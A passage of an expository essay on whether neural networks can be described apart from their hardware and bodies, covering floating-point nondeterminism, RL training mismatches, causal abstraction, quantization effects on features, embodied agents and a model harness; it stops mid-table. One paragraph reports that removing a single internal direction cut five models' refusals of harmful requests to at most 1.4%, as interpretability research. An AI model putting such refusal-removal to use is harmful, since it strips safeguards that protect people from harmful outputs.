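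The figure of 9.15 points amounts to fewer than three problems on a test of 30. On MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by only about 1 point. This is expected if a swapped token is about as likely to turn a wrong answer into a right one as the reverse, because such changes tend to cancel out over many problems. A researcher who compares two models on a short test can still be misled, so Yuan and colleagues recommend either averaging many runs or using 32-bit arithmetic.

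Averaging over many answers removes most of the difference between number formats. Qi and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem from a small reasoning model, using three formats. When allowed long answers, the model scored 29.9% on AIME'24 in bfloat16, 30.9% in another 16-bit format and 28.4% in a 32-bit format. On a second mathematics test, all three scores were between 62% and 63.1%. These results give no sign that the model needs a particular format to do well.

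Some calculations can give slightly different numbers but still lead to the same choice. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, compared multiplications done alone and in a batch of 16, with 1,024 output scores each. In 10,000 trials, the numbers differed slightly, but the same output always had the highest score. If the errors in different scores were independent, about 1.4% of the choices in bfloat16 should have changed. Yashwanth found that the errors were correlated, and scores that shift together stay in the same order. But this small study tested only a single multiplication with random matrices. A real model has many layers, and Cooper and colleagues' results show that its errors do sometimes change the choice.

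Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that identical bits are the wrong goal. Because a language model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, they would rather developers keep those probabilities and the meaning of the answers stable. They also report that a single answer at temperature 0 can hide failures, including rare dangerous answers, that repeated sampling reveals. That is a good reason to sample many times, but it isn't an argument against reproducible arithmetic, which also allows repeated sampling. LMSYS's deterministic mode, for example, works at higher temperatures, where the same seed always gives the same answer and a new seed can give a different one.

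### Training with one arithmetic and sampling with another

Rounding matters more in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it generated itself. Developers sample answers from the model, score them, and change the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. To save time, they usually generate the answers with one program, the sampler, and calculate the weight changes with another, the trainer. Both programs load the same weights, but they use different kernels and so assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

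Let π(y) be the trainer's probability for an answer y, μ(y) the sampler's, and R(y) the answer's score. Training should follow the average of

R(y) × (gradient of log π(y))

over answers drawn with probability π. The answers actually come from the sampler, so any answer that the sampler produces too often has too much influence. Developers can correct this by multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y), a method called importance sampling. If π(y) is 0.5 and μ(y) is 0.4, each occurrence of y counts 1.25 times, and 0.4 × 1.25 restores the intended 0.5.

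With long answers, this correction becomes unstable. The ratio for an answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so if the trainer's probability is just 0.1% higher at each of 5,000 tokens, the answer is weighted by 1.001^5000, or about 148. A few such answers could dominate a training step. Developers therefore cap the largest ratios or discard the answers that have them, which makes training steadier but leaves some bias. They can also correct each token separately. However, *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this adjusts only the probability of the next token and does not correct for the difference in how often each program would have produced the text before it.

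Thinking Machines compared three versions of the same training run on mathematics problems. When nothing corrected for numerical differences between the sampler and the trainer, the model's scores collapsed partway through. Training went smoothly with importance sampling, which corrects for those differences, and also without it when the sampler and the trainer produced identical bits. Differences in rounding were therefore enough to ruin the training in this experiment, although a single set-up can't show how often that happens.

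Qi and colleagues have two objections to importance sampling. They estimate that current versions add about 25% to the compute needed for training. The correction also leaves the weights tuned to the trainer's arithmetic, although users will run the model on the sampler, and they argue that this mismatch lowers performance. If they are right, ordinary training could make a digital network rely on its low-level software.

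Qi and colleagues propose going back to FP16, an older 16-bit format with 5 bits for the exponent and 10 for the digits. Its steps are eight times finer than bfloat16's, so neighbouring numbers between 16 and 32 are only about 0.016 apart. Its range is much narrower, so very small gradients can round to zero. Developers prevent this by multiplying the training error by a large factor before calculating the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, FP16 made training more stable for several kinds of model and several training methods.

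They claim that FP16 virtually eliminates the mismatch, but FP16 does not make results identical. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's accuracy on AIME'24 still varied by 5.7 points in FP16, compared with 9.2 in bfloat16. For the Llama-based reasoning model, the variation was slightly larger in FP16 than in bfloat16.

Mixture-of-experts models need a further remedy, because they send each token to a few of their many subnetworks, and a tiny difference in rounding can change which ones they use. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a method that records the sampler's choices of subnetwork and makes the trainer use the same ones.

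Developers can also make a whole training run repeatable. LMSYS and its collaborators ran the same reinforcement learning twice and got identical training curves. Their sampler and trainer may still have differed from each other, since a mismatch that was the same in both runs would also give identical curves. LMSYS lists exact agreement between the two programs as future work.

### Identical results on different machines

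Cooper and colleagues removed most of the remaining differences between GPUs. Their kernels avoid the tensor cores and use the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units, where the IEEE 754 standard fixes the result of every operation to the last bit. The order of additions depends only on the size of the matrices. In seven test multiplications, an A100, an L40S and an H100 gave bit-for-bit identical results.

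Cooper and colleagues then ran whole models with these kernels. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the model produced the same text for every problem on all three GPUs. In the remaining combination, the text for one problem diverged at a single token, where two candidates tied exactly for the highest score on the H100, but the final answer was the same on all three GPUs. They traced the divergence to the attention step, which still used the ordinary kernels.

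Using 32-bit arithmetic with ordinary kernels also worked well, with at most 0.51% of problems diverging. But higher precision only makes swaps rarer. If rounding errors are ten times smaller, about a tenth as many tokens swap, but two tokens can always be so nearly tied that the remaining error swaps them. Performing exactly specified operations in a fixed order eliminates the rounding differences that cause swaps.

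Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, extended this to training and to other kinds of machine. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights so that anyone can repeat any step of its training and check that the result matches to the last bit. The check works on Nvidia GPUs, on two families of ordinary processor and on Apple's chips. To achieve this, they had to settle many details that programmers usually leave to the machine:

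- Every sum has one fixed order, including the sums that combine results from different machines.
- When a calculation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, the machine rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Many chips can do both at once and round only at the end.
- Each random number depends only on the seed and on its position in the sequence, and so does not depend on how the machine divides the work.
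- Numbers too small to store at full precision become 0, because Apple's GPUs treat them that way.

The last rule matches the behaviour that OpenAI's deep linear network used to classify digits.

Reproducibility made training slow. On six linked machines with eight GPUs each, optimized standard software was about five times as fast as Donaghy and colleagues' system, even though their system used faster 8-bit arithmetic and the standard software used bfloat16. When both used bfloat16 on a single machine, the standard software was about 12 times as fast.

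Badash and colleagues used their tests of GPU tensor cores to write a program that imitates each generation of GPU on an ordinary processor. Its results matched the GPUs' to the last bit in all 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. An auditor could use such a program to check whether a company ran the calculation it claims, but would need to know which type of GPU the company used. The program covers only matrix multiplication, so it cannot yet reproduce a whole model's output.

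### Is the arithmetic part of the network?

These methods make a network's output independent of the machine by including the arithmetic in the network's description. The network's weights and design determine its scores only approximately. To determine them exactly, the description must also specify the number format, the order of additions and the rounding rules. Donaghy and colleagues chose one set of rules for every machine, but even that set includes a fact about Apple's GPUs. Badash and colleagues need a separate set for each generation of Nvidia GPU.

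How much a description of the network must include depends on what it is used to predict. The weights and design are nearly enough to predict accuracy on a large test, since changing the GPU moves the result by about a percentage point. Predicting the exact wording of a long answer in bfloat16 also requires knowing the batch size and type of GPU, unless the software fixes the order of additions.

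Rules for rounding and adding numbers are abstract, and any digital computer can follow them, though perhaps slowly. A network specified with such rules is therefore separable from its chip, by the definition of separability, even when the task is to reproduce every bit. The rules are also far simpler than the physics of a GPU, so digital networks do not support the claim that no usable abstract description exists.

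Digital engineers made a similar trade when they gave up part of the voltage range and some speed so that small electrical differences would not affect individual bits. The rounding rules now do the same for whole sums. Thompson and Layzell could not complete their description of the tone discriminator, but Badash and colleagues could find all the missing details of a GPU's matrix multiplication by experiment. Their program can reproduce an A100's multiplications without an A100.

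## Do explanations of a network's internal workings survive a change of implementation?

The rules for a digital network's arithmetic are exact, but nobody can see how the network reaches an answer by reading its billions of weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a much shorter description that names the steps of a procedure and the parts of the network that carry them out. This description is a further level of abstraction above the arithmetic.

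Most of their findings concern features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in a network's internal activity that researchers treat as one unit of meaning, such as a pattern that distinguishes singular from plural subjects. A circuit is a small set of a network's parts and connections that can do most of one task without the rest of the network. In a language model, these parts are often attention heads, which carry information from one token to another.

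Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, points out that researchers typically look for features in the full-precision version of a model, although developers often release a quantized version, which stores each weight in fewer bits. An explanation that fits the full-precision version might not fit the quantized one, even if users notice no difference between them.

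### Swapping an internal value between two runs

Outputs alone can't confirm a claim about a network's workings, because different procedures can give the same answers. Causal abstraction is a stricter test. An explanation passes if changing one of its variables has the same effect as changing the matching part of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the requirement as

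τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the explanation, and i is a change to the network. The function ω gives the matching change to the explanation, and τ translates the network's internal state into values of the explanation's variables.

Their main example is a task that psychologists use to study abstract thinking in infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of symbols and decides whether the same relation holds in both. AA and BB match, because the symbols within each pair are the same. AB and CD also match, because the symbols within each pair differ. AA and BC don't match. One explanation of how a subject succeeds has three variables:

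B₁ = are the first two symbols the same?

B₂ = are the last two symbols the same?

C = do B₁ and B₂ agree?

The following network, a simplified version of theirs, does the task when each symbol is a 0 or a 1:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

y = |(h₁ + h₂) − (h₃ + h₄)|

The network answers "match" when y is 0. Suppose a researcher thinks that h₁ and h₂ together carry B₁. She can test this with an interchange intervention, in which she runs the network on two inputs and copies part of its internal state from one run into the other.

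| Run | Input | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | No match |
| Source | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | No match |
| Base, with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | Match |

The explanation predicts this result. Its B₁ now comes from the source, where the first two symbols differ, and its B₂ comes from the base, where the last two also differ, so B₁ and B₂ agree. Neither input produces this result in an ordinary run. The test can also reject a wrong hypothesis. If the researcher thinks h₁ alone carries B₁ and copies only h₁, the network still outputs "no match", which contradicts the prediction.

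Trained networks seldom match an explanation this neatly. Geiger and colleagues report that in a network that had learned the task from examples, no set of individual units matched the explanation's variables, but weighted combinations of units did. Researchers can find such combinations by rotating the axes along which they measure a layer's activity. A method called distributed alignment search adjusts the rotation until the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible. The success rate is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

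### When every explanation passes

The definition of causal abstraction allows the mapping between network and explanation to be any reversible function, not just a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under mild conditions this makes the test for causal abstraction uninformative, because an arbitrarily complicated mapping lets any explanation of a task pass for any network that does the task. The main conditions are that different inputs always produce different internal states, and that every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.

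The proof works because, if each input leaves a distinct state, a complicated enough mapping can identify the input from the state. It can then work out what the explanation predicts after a swap and select a state that makes the network give that answer. The mapping therefore performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network. Sutter and colleagues show that different inputs almost certainly leave distinct states in untrained transformers, the usual design of language model, if the numbers have unlimited precision. Real machines round numbers, so two inputs could in principle leave the same state.

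Their experiments show that researchers can find such mappings in practice. In the test sentences, two people appear and one then gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. The explanation had one internal variable, which recorded whether the giver was named first or second. With a neural network as the mapping, the swaps succeeded 100% of the time in language models with random weights. They also succeeded in trained models that were too small to learn the task.

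When Sutter and colleagues allowed only rotations and similar linear mappings, the results followed the model's actual ability more closely, and were nearly perfect only after training was complete. But they admit they can't give a formal reason for preferring linear mappings, and some networks may store information in ways that no linear mapping can find. Researchers therefore risk missing real structure if they allow only simple mappings, and can find structure that isn't there if they allow complicated ones.

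Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and still defend the definition. They argue that even a complicated mapping gives the researcher control over the network, so the network implements the procedure in a minimal sense. A good explanation must also predict what the system will do with untried inputs. If a child really compares two relations, she should succeed when arrows replace the faces in the test, provided she can tell up from down. An explanation that depends on a contrived mapping is unlikely to make such predictions.

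One of the experiments with language models supports this reply. The swaps mostly failed when the test sentences shared no names with the sentences used to fit the mapping, but the mappings worked on new sentences with familiar names. Researchers therefore need to choose test inputs that differ substantially from the ones used to fit the mapping.

A later paper, *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), shows that restricting researchers to linear mappings doesn't solve the problem either. It describes a hypothetical English language model that is normal except for one extra neuron, which records whether a sentence's subject is male or female. Nothing in the model uses this neuron's value, so it can't affect the output. Yet a linear mapping can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the next verb is "is" or "are".

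Some made-up numbers show how. Let n be the model's signal for the verb, −1 for singular and +1 for plural, and let g be the unused neuron, −2 for male and +2 for female. The mapping replaces g and n with their sum and difference:

s = g + n, d = g − n

For a sentence about a man, g = −2 and n = −1, so s = −3 and d = −1. For one about a woman, g = 2 and n = −1, so s = 1. Copying s from the second run into the first gives s = 1 and d = −1. Converting back gives n = (s − d)/2 = 1, so the model now writes "are". The difference in gender has changed n, which controls the verb, although the model never connects gender to the verb.

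Sutter and colleagues found the same effect in real models on subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. Successful swaps are therefore necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful. These problems come from the researcher's freedom to choose a mapping, not from hardware, so they would arise even on a machine with perfect arithmetic.

### Features in a quantized copy

Duan tested directly whether features survive a change in number format. He used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that other researchers had trained to translate a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. For Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, the list contained 16,384 features. Duan kept the autoencoder frozen and ran the same 500,000 tokens through the original model and its quantized copies, so that only the model's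 weights differed.

The quantization was simple rounding. Weights are divided into groups, and with b bits per weight, the gap between neighbouring values in a group is

step = largest absolute weight in the group / (2^(b−1) − 1)

If the largest weight is 0.63, the step is 0.01 with 7 bits and 0.09 with 4 bits. A weight of 0.237 then becomes 0.24 with 7 bits and 0.27 with 4 bits.

Duan calculated the correlation between each feature's token-by-token activity in the two versions of the model. The correlation is 1 if the two sets of readings rise and fall in exact proportion. He counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9, as degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and as damaged if it was lower. He also measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. A perplexity of 46 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 46 equally likely tokens.

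| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity, short blocks of text | Change in perplexity, longer context | Features that survived | Features damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.62% | +0.82% | 99.1% | 0% |
| 7 | −5.65% | −6.49% | 81.3% | 0% |
| 6 | +3.99% | −3.45% | 51.3% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.72% | Not measured | 27.7% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.08% | Not measured | 12.4% | 54.7% |

With 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than the original, but 18.7% of its active features had degraded. With 6 bits, about half of the active features survived, and whether perplexity rose or fell depended on how Duan measured it. A developer who checked only perplexity could therefore choose a format that changes much of what the feature reader measures.

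The improvement at 7 bits is not strong evidence that rounding helped, because the original model already predicted the test text poorly, with a perplexity of 458.5 on short blocks and 46.4 with longer context. But Duan's main point would still hold if perplexity had stayed about the same while many features changed.

Features with strong signals survived best. With 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Duan explains that rounding disturbs all features, but weak signals are easier to blur. Setting the smallest weights to zero, another way of compressing a model, harmed mostly the same features.

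The share of features that survive depends on the threshold. In Pythia-70M, the other model Duan tested, 62% of features survived 6-bit quantization at the usual threshold of 0.9, compared with 80% at 0.8 and 44% at 0.95. Both models are small, and developers often use quantization methods that control errors more carefully than simple rounding.

The reader was also fitted to the original model. If quantization slightly alters the pattern of activity that carries a feature, later layers may respond to the new pattern just as well, while the old reader measures it less accurately. The feature would then count as degraded even though the model still used it the same way. Training a new reader for each copy wouldn't easily solve this problem, because readers trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features. An interchange intervention on the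 same feature in both versions would be more informative, but Duan measured only correlations and left causal tests to later work.

### Equal accuracy from different circuits

Perplexity misses changes in features because a score for outputs reveals little about how a system produced them. As an extreme example, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, built one network whose units feed into each other in loops and another in which signals only move forwards. At the moment the networks respond, their outputs depend on the input in exactly the same way, so behavioural tests at that moment cannot distinguish them. Recording a single internal unit for about 17 trials gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network.

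The researchers also trained 30 small networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and report whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find each network's circuit, they let it read two different strings, copied the activity of some of its six internal units from one run into the other, and continued with the same ending. A set of units counted as sufficient if the network then gave the answer implied by the copied activity more than 90% of the time. The smallest sufficient set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

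Language models differed in a similar way. To name the recipient in a sentence, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads, while five models of the same design trained by other researchers needed two. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. Three other models, related to one another, recalled the capitals of countries almost perfectly. The one with 1.5 billion weights needed two heads, while those with 0.5 and 3 billion weights needed three.

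However, circuit size can exaggerate the difference between networks. With a 90% threshold, if the best pair of heads succeeds in 91% of swaps in one model and 89% in another, the first model's circuit has two heads and the second's has at least three, although the pairs are almost equally good. In one language model, the circuit size for a 95% threshold went from two heads to three and back to two during the second half of training.

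Two circuits with different parts may also carry out the same procedure. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied models that copy a token from earlier in a text. They extracted 75 circuits from five models, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, and those for rare tokens tended to be larger. But connections found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The researchers' method can detect such differences in mechanism, since it found one in models trained to use two separate rules.

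Even the amount of overlap between circuits depends on how researchers measure it. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares two versions of a model that predicts steps in mathematical proofs. The versions appeared to share many attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but far fewer when ties were broken at random.

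Researchers therefore can't conclude that two networks work the same way just because they are equally accurate, or that they work differently just because their circuits differ. They have to intervene inside both networks and check whether the parts play the same role. There is at least some reason to expect a quantized copy to work like the original, because its weights are close to the original's, whereas networks trained from different random starting points may have very different weights.

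Such interventions can reveal a lot about important behaviour. He and colleagues studied five models that refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests. Removing a single direction (a weighted combination of units) from the models' internal activity cut refusals to at most 1.4%. The original refusal rates did not show that refusal depended on a single direction.

### A microprocessor that resists analysis

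A system can be hard to explain even if it is completely separable from its hardware. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording made this point in their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip with about 3,500 transistors that powered early home computers and games consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works. The simulation treated its transistors as switches and ran three video games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, so the chip's behaviour didn't depend on any particular piece of silicon.

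Jonas and Kording disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time and checked which games still started, much as a neuroscientist studies the effects of damage to an animal's brain. Some transistors were necessary only for Donkey Kong, although no transistor on the chip is specialized for a particular game. Each is part of a general-purpose component, such as one that adds numbers, and the other games could start without what that transistor contributed.

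Other methods, such as measuring correlations between the activity of different transistors, also found patterns but didn't reveal how the chip processes instructions. The researchers could observe and disable any transistor, so the failure wasn't due to missing data or obscure physics. If someone already suspected that a certain register held a game's score, they could have confirmed it with an interchange intervention, by copying the register's contents from one run to another and checking that the score changed as predicted. But they would first have to think of the register as a unit, and they wouldn't get that idea from a list of transistors whose loss breaks the game.

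Thompson had likewise clamped cells to find which parts of his evolved circuit mattered, but this did not show him how they worked. The explanation depended partly on the chip's physics, but the microprocessor shows that a researcher could be just as puzzled by a circuit that uses no unusual physics.

### Rounding errors and unexplained behaviour

Whether hardware limits interpretability today depends on how large its effects are compared with the gaps in existing explanations. Researchers have no common scale for those gaps, but some results indicate their size. A circuit that meets He and colleagues' 90% threshold can still give the wrong result in almost a tenth of swaps. The gaps can be much larger in circuits tested less strictly. A common test keeps every outgoing connection from each part of the circuit, including connections that the circuit leaves out. When Bayat Makou and colleagues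 kept only the connections in the circuit, its accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower.

These circuits also cover only narrow tasks, such as copying a token or choosing between two names. They leave most of what a language model does unexplained.

By comparison, changing the GPU moves accuracy on a large test by only about one percentage point, and it probably changes the model's internal activity only slightly. In Duan's checks, 7-bit quantization changed Gemma's token scores by an average of 0.58, about nine times the typical change in the gap between the top two scores when Cooper and colleagues switched GPUs. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the figures come from different models and measure slightly different things. With 8 bits instead of 7, the errors in the weights were half as large, and 99.1% of features survived. Changing the GPU disturbs the scores even less, so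 it should leave nearly all features intact.

Researchers interpreting digital networks currently have much less trouble with hardware than with finding the right variables, choosing a mapping that doesn't itself perform the computation attributed to the network, and testing explanations on new inputs. If rounding did affect a result, they could repeat the experiment with reproducible arithmetic.

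Quantization to 7 bits or fewer is a more serious concern because it may change enough features to make an explanation of the original model unreliable. But researchers can study the quantized model directly, since it is also a digital network. He and colleagues ran the largest model they examined, which has 7.6 billion weights, at four bits per weight. They could still establish how many attention heads were enough for its tasks, without having to assume that its circuits matched those of the full-precision version.

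## Can a network's function be read without its body and surroundings?

Researchers who study a network's internal workings usually choose its inputs. But when a network controls a body, its outputs move the body, and the movement changes what the sensors detect, which becomes the network's next input. The same network can therefore receive very different inputs in two different bodies, and may do something different in each.

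### Two systems that drive each other

Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, treats an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems. A dynamical system is one whose current state determines how it changes next, and coupling means that each system's state affects how the other changes:

dx_A/dt = A(x_A; S(x_E))

dx_E/dt = E(x_E; M(x_A))

Here x_A is the state of the agent and x_E is the state of the environment, and A and E are the rules for how each changes. S describes how the environment affects the agent through its senses, and M describes how the agent affects the environment through its muscles or motors. To study a network in a body, a researcher can let x_A be the state of the network and include the body's state in x_E.

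We can't predict the agent's behaviour from its equation alone, because solving it requires the environment's state, x_E, at every moment, and that state depends on what the agent has been doing. Beer concludes that behaviour generally arises from the interaction between the two systems.

A made-up neuron shows how much can depend on the second equation. Its activity s follows the rule

ds/dt = −s + 4H(s) + I

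where I is the input, and H(s) is 1 if s is above 0 and 0 otherwise. Call the neuron "on" when s is above 0. If the input stays fixed, s settles at I + 4 when the neuron is on and at I when it is off. An input above 0 therefore always turns the neuron on, and an input below −4 always turns it off. Between those values it stays as it was.

Suppose the neuron swings a leg forwards while it is on and backwards while it is off. A sensor lowers I as the leg moves forwards and raises I as the leg moves back. When the neuron is on, I falls slowly until it passes −4 and the neuron turns off. The leg then moves back and I rises until it passes 0, which turns the neuron on again. This cycle keeps the leg swinging, so the neuron works as a clock.

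In a second body, the sensor faces the other way, so moving the leg forwards raises I. If I begins at −2, a neuron that starts on stays on, and one that starts off stays off. The neuron works as a memory of its starting state, although its equation is unchanged.

### One network for two tasks

Izquierdo and Bührmann (2008), in *Analysis of a Dynamical Recurrent Neural Network Evolved for Two Qualitatively Different Tasks*, evolved one network for both walking and chemotaxis (moving in response to differences in the concentration of a chemical). According to Candadai and Izquierdo (2018), in *Multifunctionality in embodied agents*, the same network performed both tasks in two different bodies, with no change to its parameters.

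In a recurrent network, neurons feed back into one another, so the network's response depends on its current state as well as its current input. Candadai and Izquierdo use a common rule for such neurons:

τ ds/dt = −s + (weighted outputs of connected neurons) + (weighted sensor readings)

where τ sets how quickly the neuron responds. The made-up neuron is a simple case, with τ = 1 and a single connection, of weight 4, from the neuron to itself.

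If its inputs stay fixed, a network of this kind settles into an attractor, which may be a steady state or a repeating cycle. Different inputs give it different attractors. When a body is moving, the inputs usually change before the network has settled, so its activity keeps heading towards one attractor after another. The body and its surroundings determine the sequence of inputs, and therefore the sequence of attractors. Walking legs return to the same positions with every step, whereas the concentration of a chemical depends on where the body has travelled, so the two tasks can drive the same network differently. Candadai and Izquierdo cite a 2013 model by Williams and Beer in which differences in feedback from the environment had this effect.

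Candadai and Izquierdo then asked whether a network could do two tasks in the same body. Their simulated agent was a disc that moved left and right and looked along seven rays. In one task it had to catch falling circles and avoid falling lines. In the other it had to balance a pole. Agents evolved for both tasks received no signal indicating which one they faced. An agent needed at least two neurons between its sensors and motors to do either task, and two were also enough to do both. The best two-task agent scored 95.8% at catching and avoiding objects and 95.4% at balancing. The best single-task agents scored about 98.5% on their own tasks, but agents evolved for one task did little or no better than random agents at the other.

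For part of the time, this agent's two middle neurons and its motor neurons behaved the same way in both tasks. During that time, the agent was keeping a circle on the ray at the edge of its view in the catching task and keeping the pole near the centre in the balancing task. Candadai and Izquierdo conclude that indistinguishable neural activity can produce completely different behaviours, and that the difference came from the agent's earlier actions, which had put the circle or the pole in position.

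Their conclusion is slightly too strong, because the sensory neurons are also part of the network, and their activity differed between the two tasks. A researcher who recorded all the neurons could have told the tasks apart. But to say what the agent was doing, she would still have needed to know where each ray pointed and what was there.

### Walking without a controller

A body can also do most of a task without a network. *Passive Dynamic Walking* (McGeer, 1990) describes a two-legged machine that walked down a ramp without motors or control. McGeer started it by hand, and after a few steps it settled into a steady gait. On a slope that dropped 2.5 centimetres per metre, it walked at 0.46 metres per second.

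To explain the gait, McGeer imagined a wheel with all but two spokes removed, each with a piece of the rim as a curved foot. One leg rolls forwards on its foot while the other swings from the hip like a pendulum. If the timing is right, the swinging leg arrives just as the other reaches the end of its rim, and the rolling continues on the new foot. The time per step depends on the leg's natural rate of swing, and hardly at all on the length of the step. A real machine loses energy when its feet hit the ground, and walking downhill replaces that energy.

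The machine also corrects small errors in its speed. McGeer calculated that on the 2.5% slope, such an error shrinks to 70% of its size with each step, so about 17% remains after five steps. In many robots, a controller has to make this correction.

McGeer's machine needed a slope, but engineers can add motors to the same kind of body. *Actuating a Simple 3D Passive Dynamic Walker* describes a motorized version that walked on flat ground and up a small slope. The robot's mechanical design made suitable controllers relatively easy to create. An engineer who read only such a controller could miss much of the explanation of the gait, because the shape and weight of the legs also help produce it. In other walking robots, the controller determines more of the gait. McGeer describes one whose controller sets the joint angles for the end of every step and uses feedback to reach them.

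### Is the missing part computation or function?

Someone who thinks networks can be understood apart from their bodies can reply that a network's response to every possible input is a fact about the network alone. The made-up neuron turns on when its input is above 0, turns off when its input is below −4, and otherwise stays as it was. A researcher could discover this on a bench with no leg attached. She couldn't learn from the bench test whether the neuron serves as a clock or a memory, but that is a question about its function, meaning what it does for the larger system, rather than about what it computes.

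The reply works for Izquierdo and Bührmann's network. Its parameters were the same in both bodies, so the same starting state and sequence of inputs would produce the same response in either. If "computation" means this way of responding to inputs, the network performed one computation that had two functions. A researcher could also predict both behaviours by combining the network's equations with those of each body. The case therefore doesn't support the claim that no usable abstract description exists.

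When the same network makes one body walk but not another, its responses can be described without mentioning either body. But a complete list of them would include a vast number of input sequences that neither body ever produces, and nothing in the network marks the ones that matter. An explanation usually picks out a few of the responses and says what they achieve. The statement "this neuron starts the next step" could be true in the walking body and make no sense in the other. So the network's walking can't be explained apart from its environment.

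The 2008 experiment also does not measure how much the network relied on the details of either body, because the body and the task changed together. To measure that, a researcher would have to keep the task the same and change, say, the length of a leg.

Some roboticists consider a robot's body and surroundings part of the computation that controls it. *A hexapod walker using a heterarchical architecture for action selection* describes Walknet, a controller for a six-legged robot that can cross unpredictable ground using only its mechanical sensors. The paper calls the body and environment "crucial elements of the computational system" because the controller relies on properties of the body, such as its geometry. For example, when the body moves forwards with several feet on the ground, the leg joints have to bend by particular amounts. A controller can measure those angles instead of calculating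 them.

Whether the body is computing depends on how one defines "computing". A researcher can say that the network computes little and the body does the rest mechanically, or that the network and body compute the angles together. Both accounts predict the same movements, and both imply that copying only the network leaves out part of what produces the walk.

### From a simulated body to a real one

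Robot engineers face this problem when they train a controller in simulation and then load it into a real robot. The program may be the same, but the real body will differ somewhat from the simulated one, and feedback can make the difference grow.

Suppose a robot is a distance x from its target, and its controller orders a correction of −kx. The motors actually move the robot by m times the ordered amount. After each correction, the remaining error is

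(1 − km)x

In the simulation m is 1, so a controller with k = 1 removes the whole error in one step. If m is 1.5 on the real robot, the robot overshoots, but the error still halves each time. If m is 2.2, the robot overshoots so far that the error grows by 20% with every correction. The controller calculates −kx correctly in all three cases.

A more cautious controller with k = 0.8 leaves 20% of the error after each step in the simulation. It also works when m is 2.2, although 76% of the error then remains after each step. Engineers can favour such controllers by training in many simulated bodies with different values of m, which helps for the same reason as evolving on several chips. As with settings copied between analogue chips, the resulting controller may perform worse on the body that the simulator describes exactly.

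McGeer's equations for his walking machine predicted quicker steps than he observed. He suspected that they left out friction between the rubber soles and the ramp, and adding a small constant force brought them roughly into line with the machine. He had no independent measurement of the friction, and a smaller mismatch remained, perhaps because the feet bounced at high speed. Leaving out friction can matter a great deal on gentle slopes. When he included it, McGeer calculated that walking would be unstable on any slope below 0.8%.

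Contact with the surroundings had a large effect in a recent simulation too. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) used a connectome, a map of an animal's neurons and their connections, to control a simulated body. Nobody had trained the network for the task. In nine arenas with 32 targets in total, the body reached an average of 30.25 targets with the original wiring, 5.80 with altered wiring and 2.20 when it moved at random. The body and arenas were the same for the original and altered networks, so they could not have done the task alone.

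But the comparison also included two simpler "informed" walkers, one that stopped when it met a wall and one that slid along it. In an arena with a long S-shaped route, the first reached one of three targets and the second reached all three. A simulator that models this kind of contact incorrectly can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of a controller's performance. All of these results come from simulated arenas, so they don't measure how well the connectome would control a physical robot.

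### A language model and its harness

A language model has no body, but its surroundings include software called a harness, which gives it a task, records earlier steps and carries out the actions it chooses. The model itself only generates text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, shows how much the harness can matter. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

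ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward the notes it keeps. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize tested each harness at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
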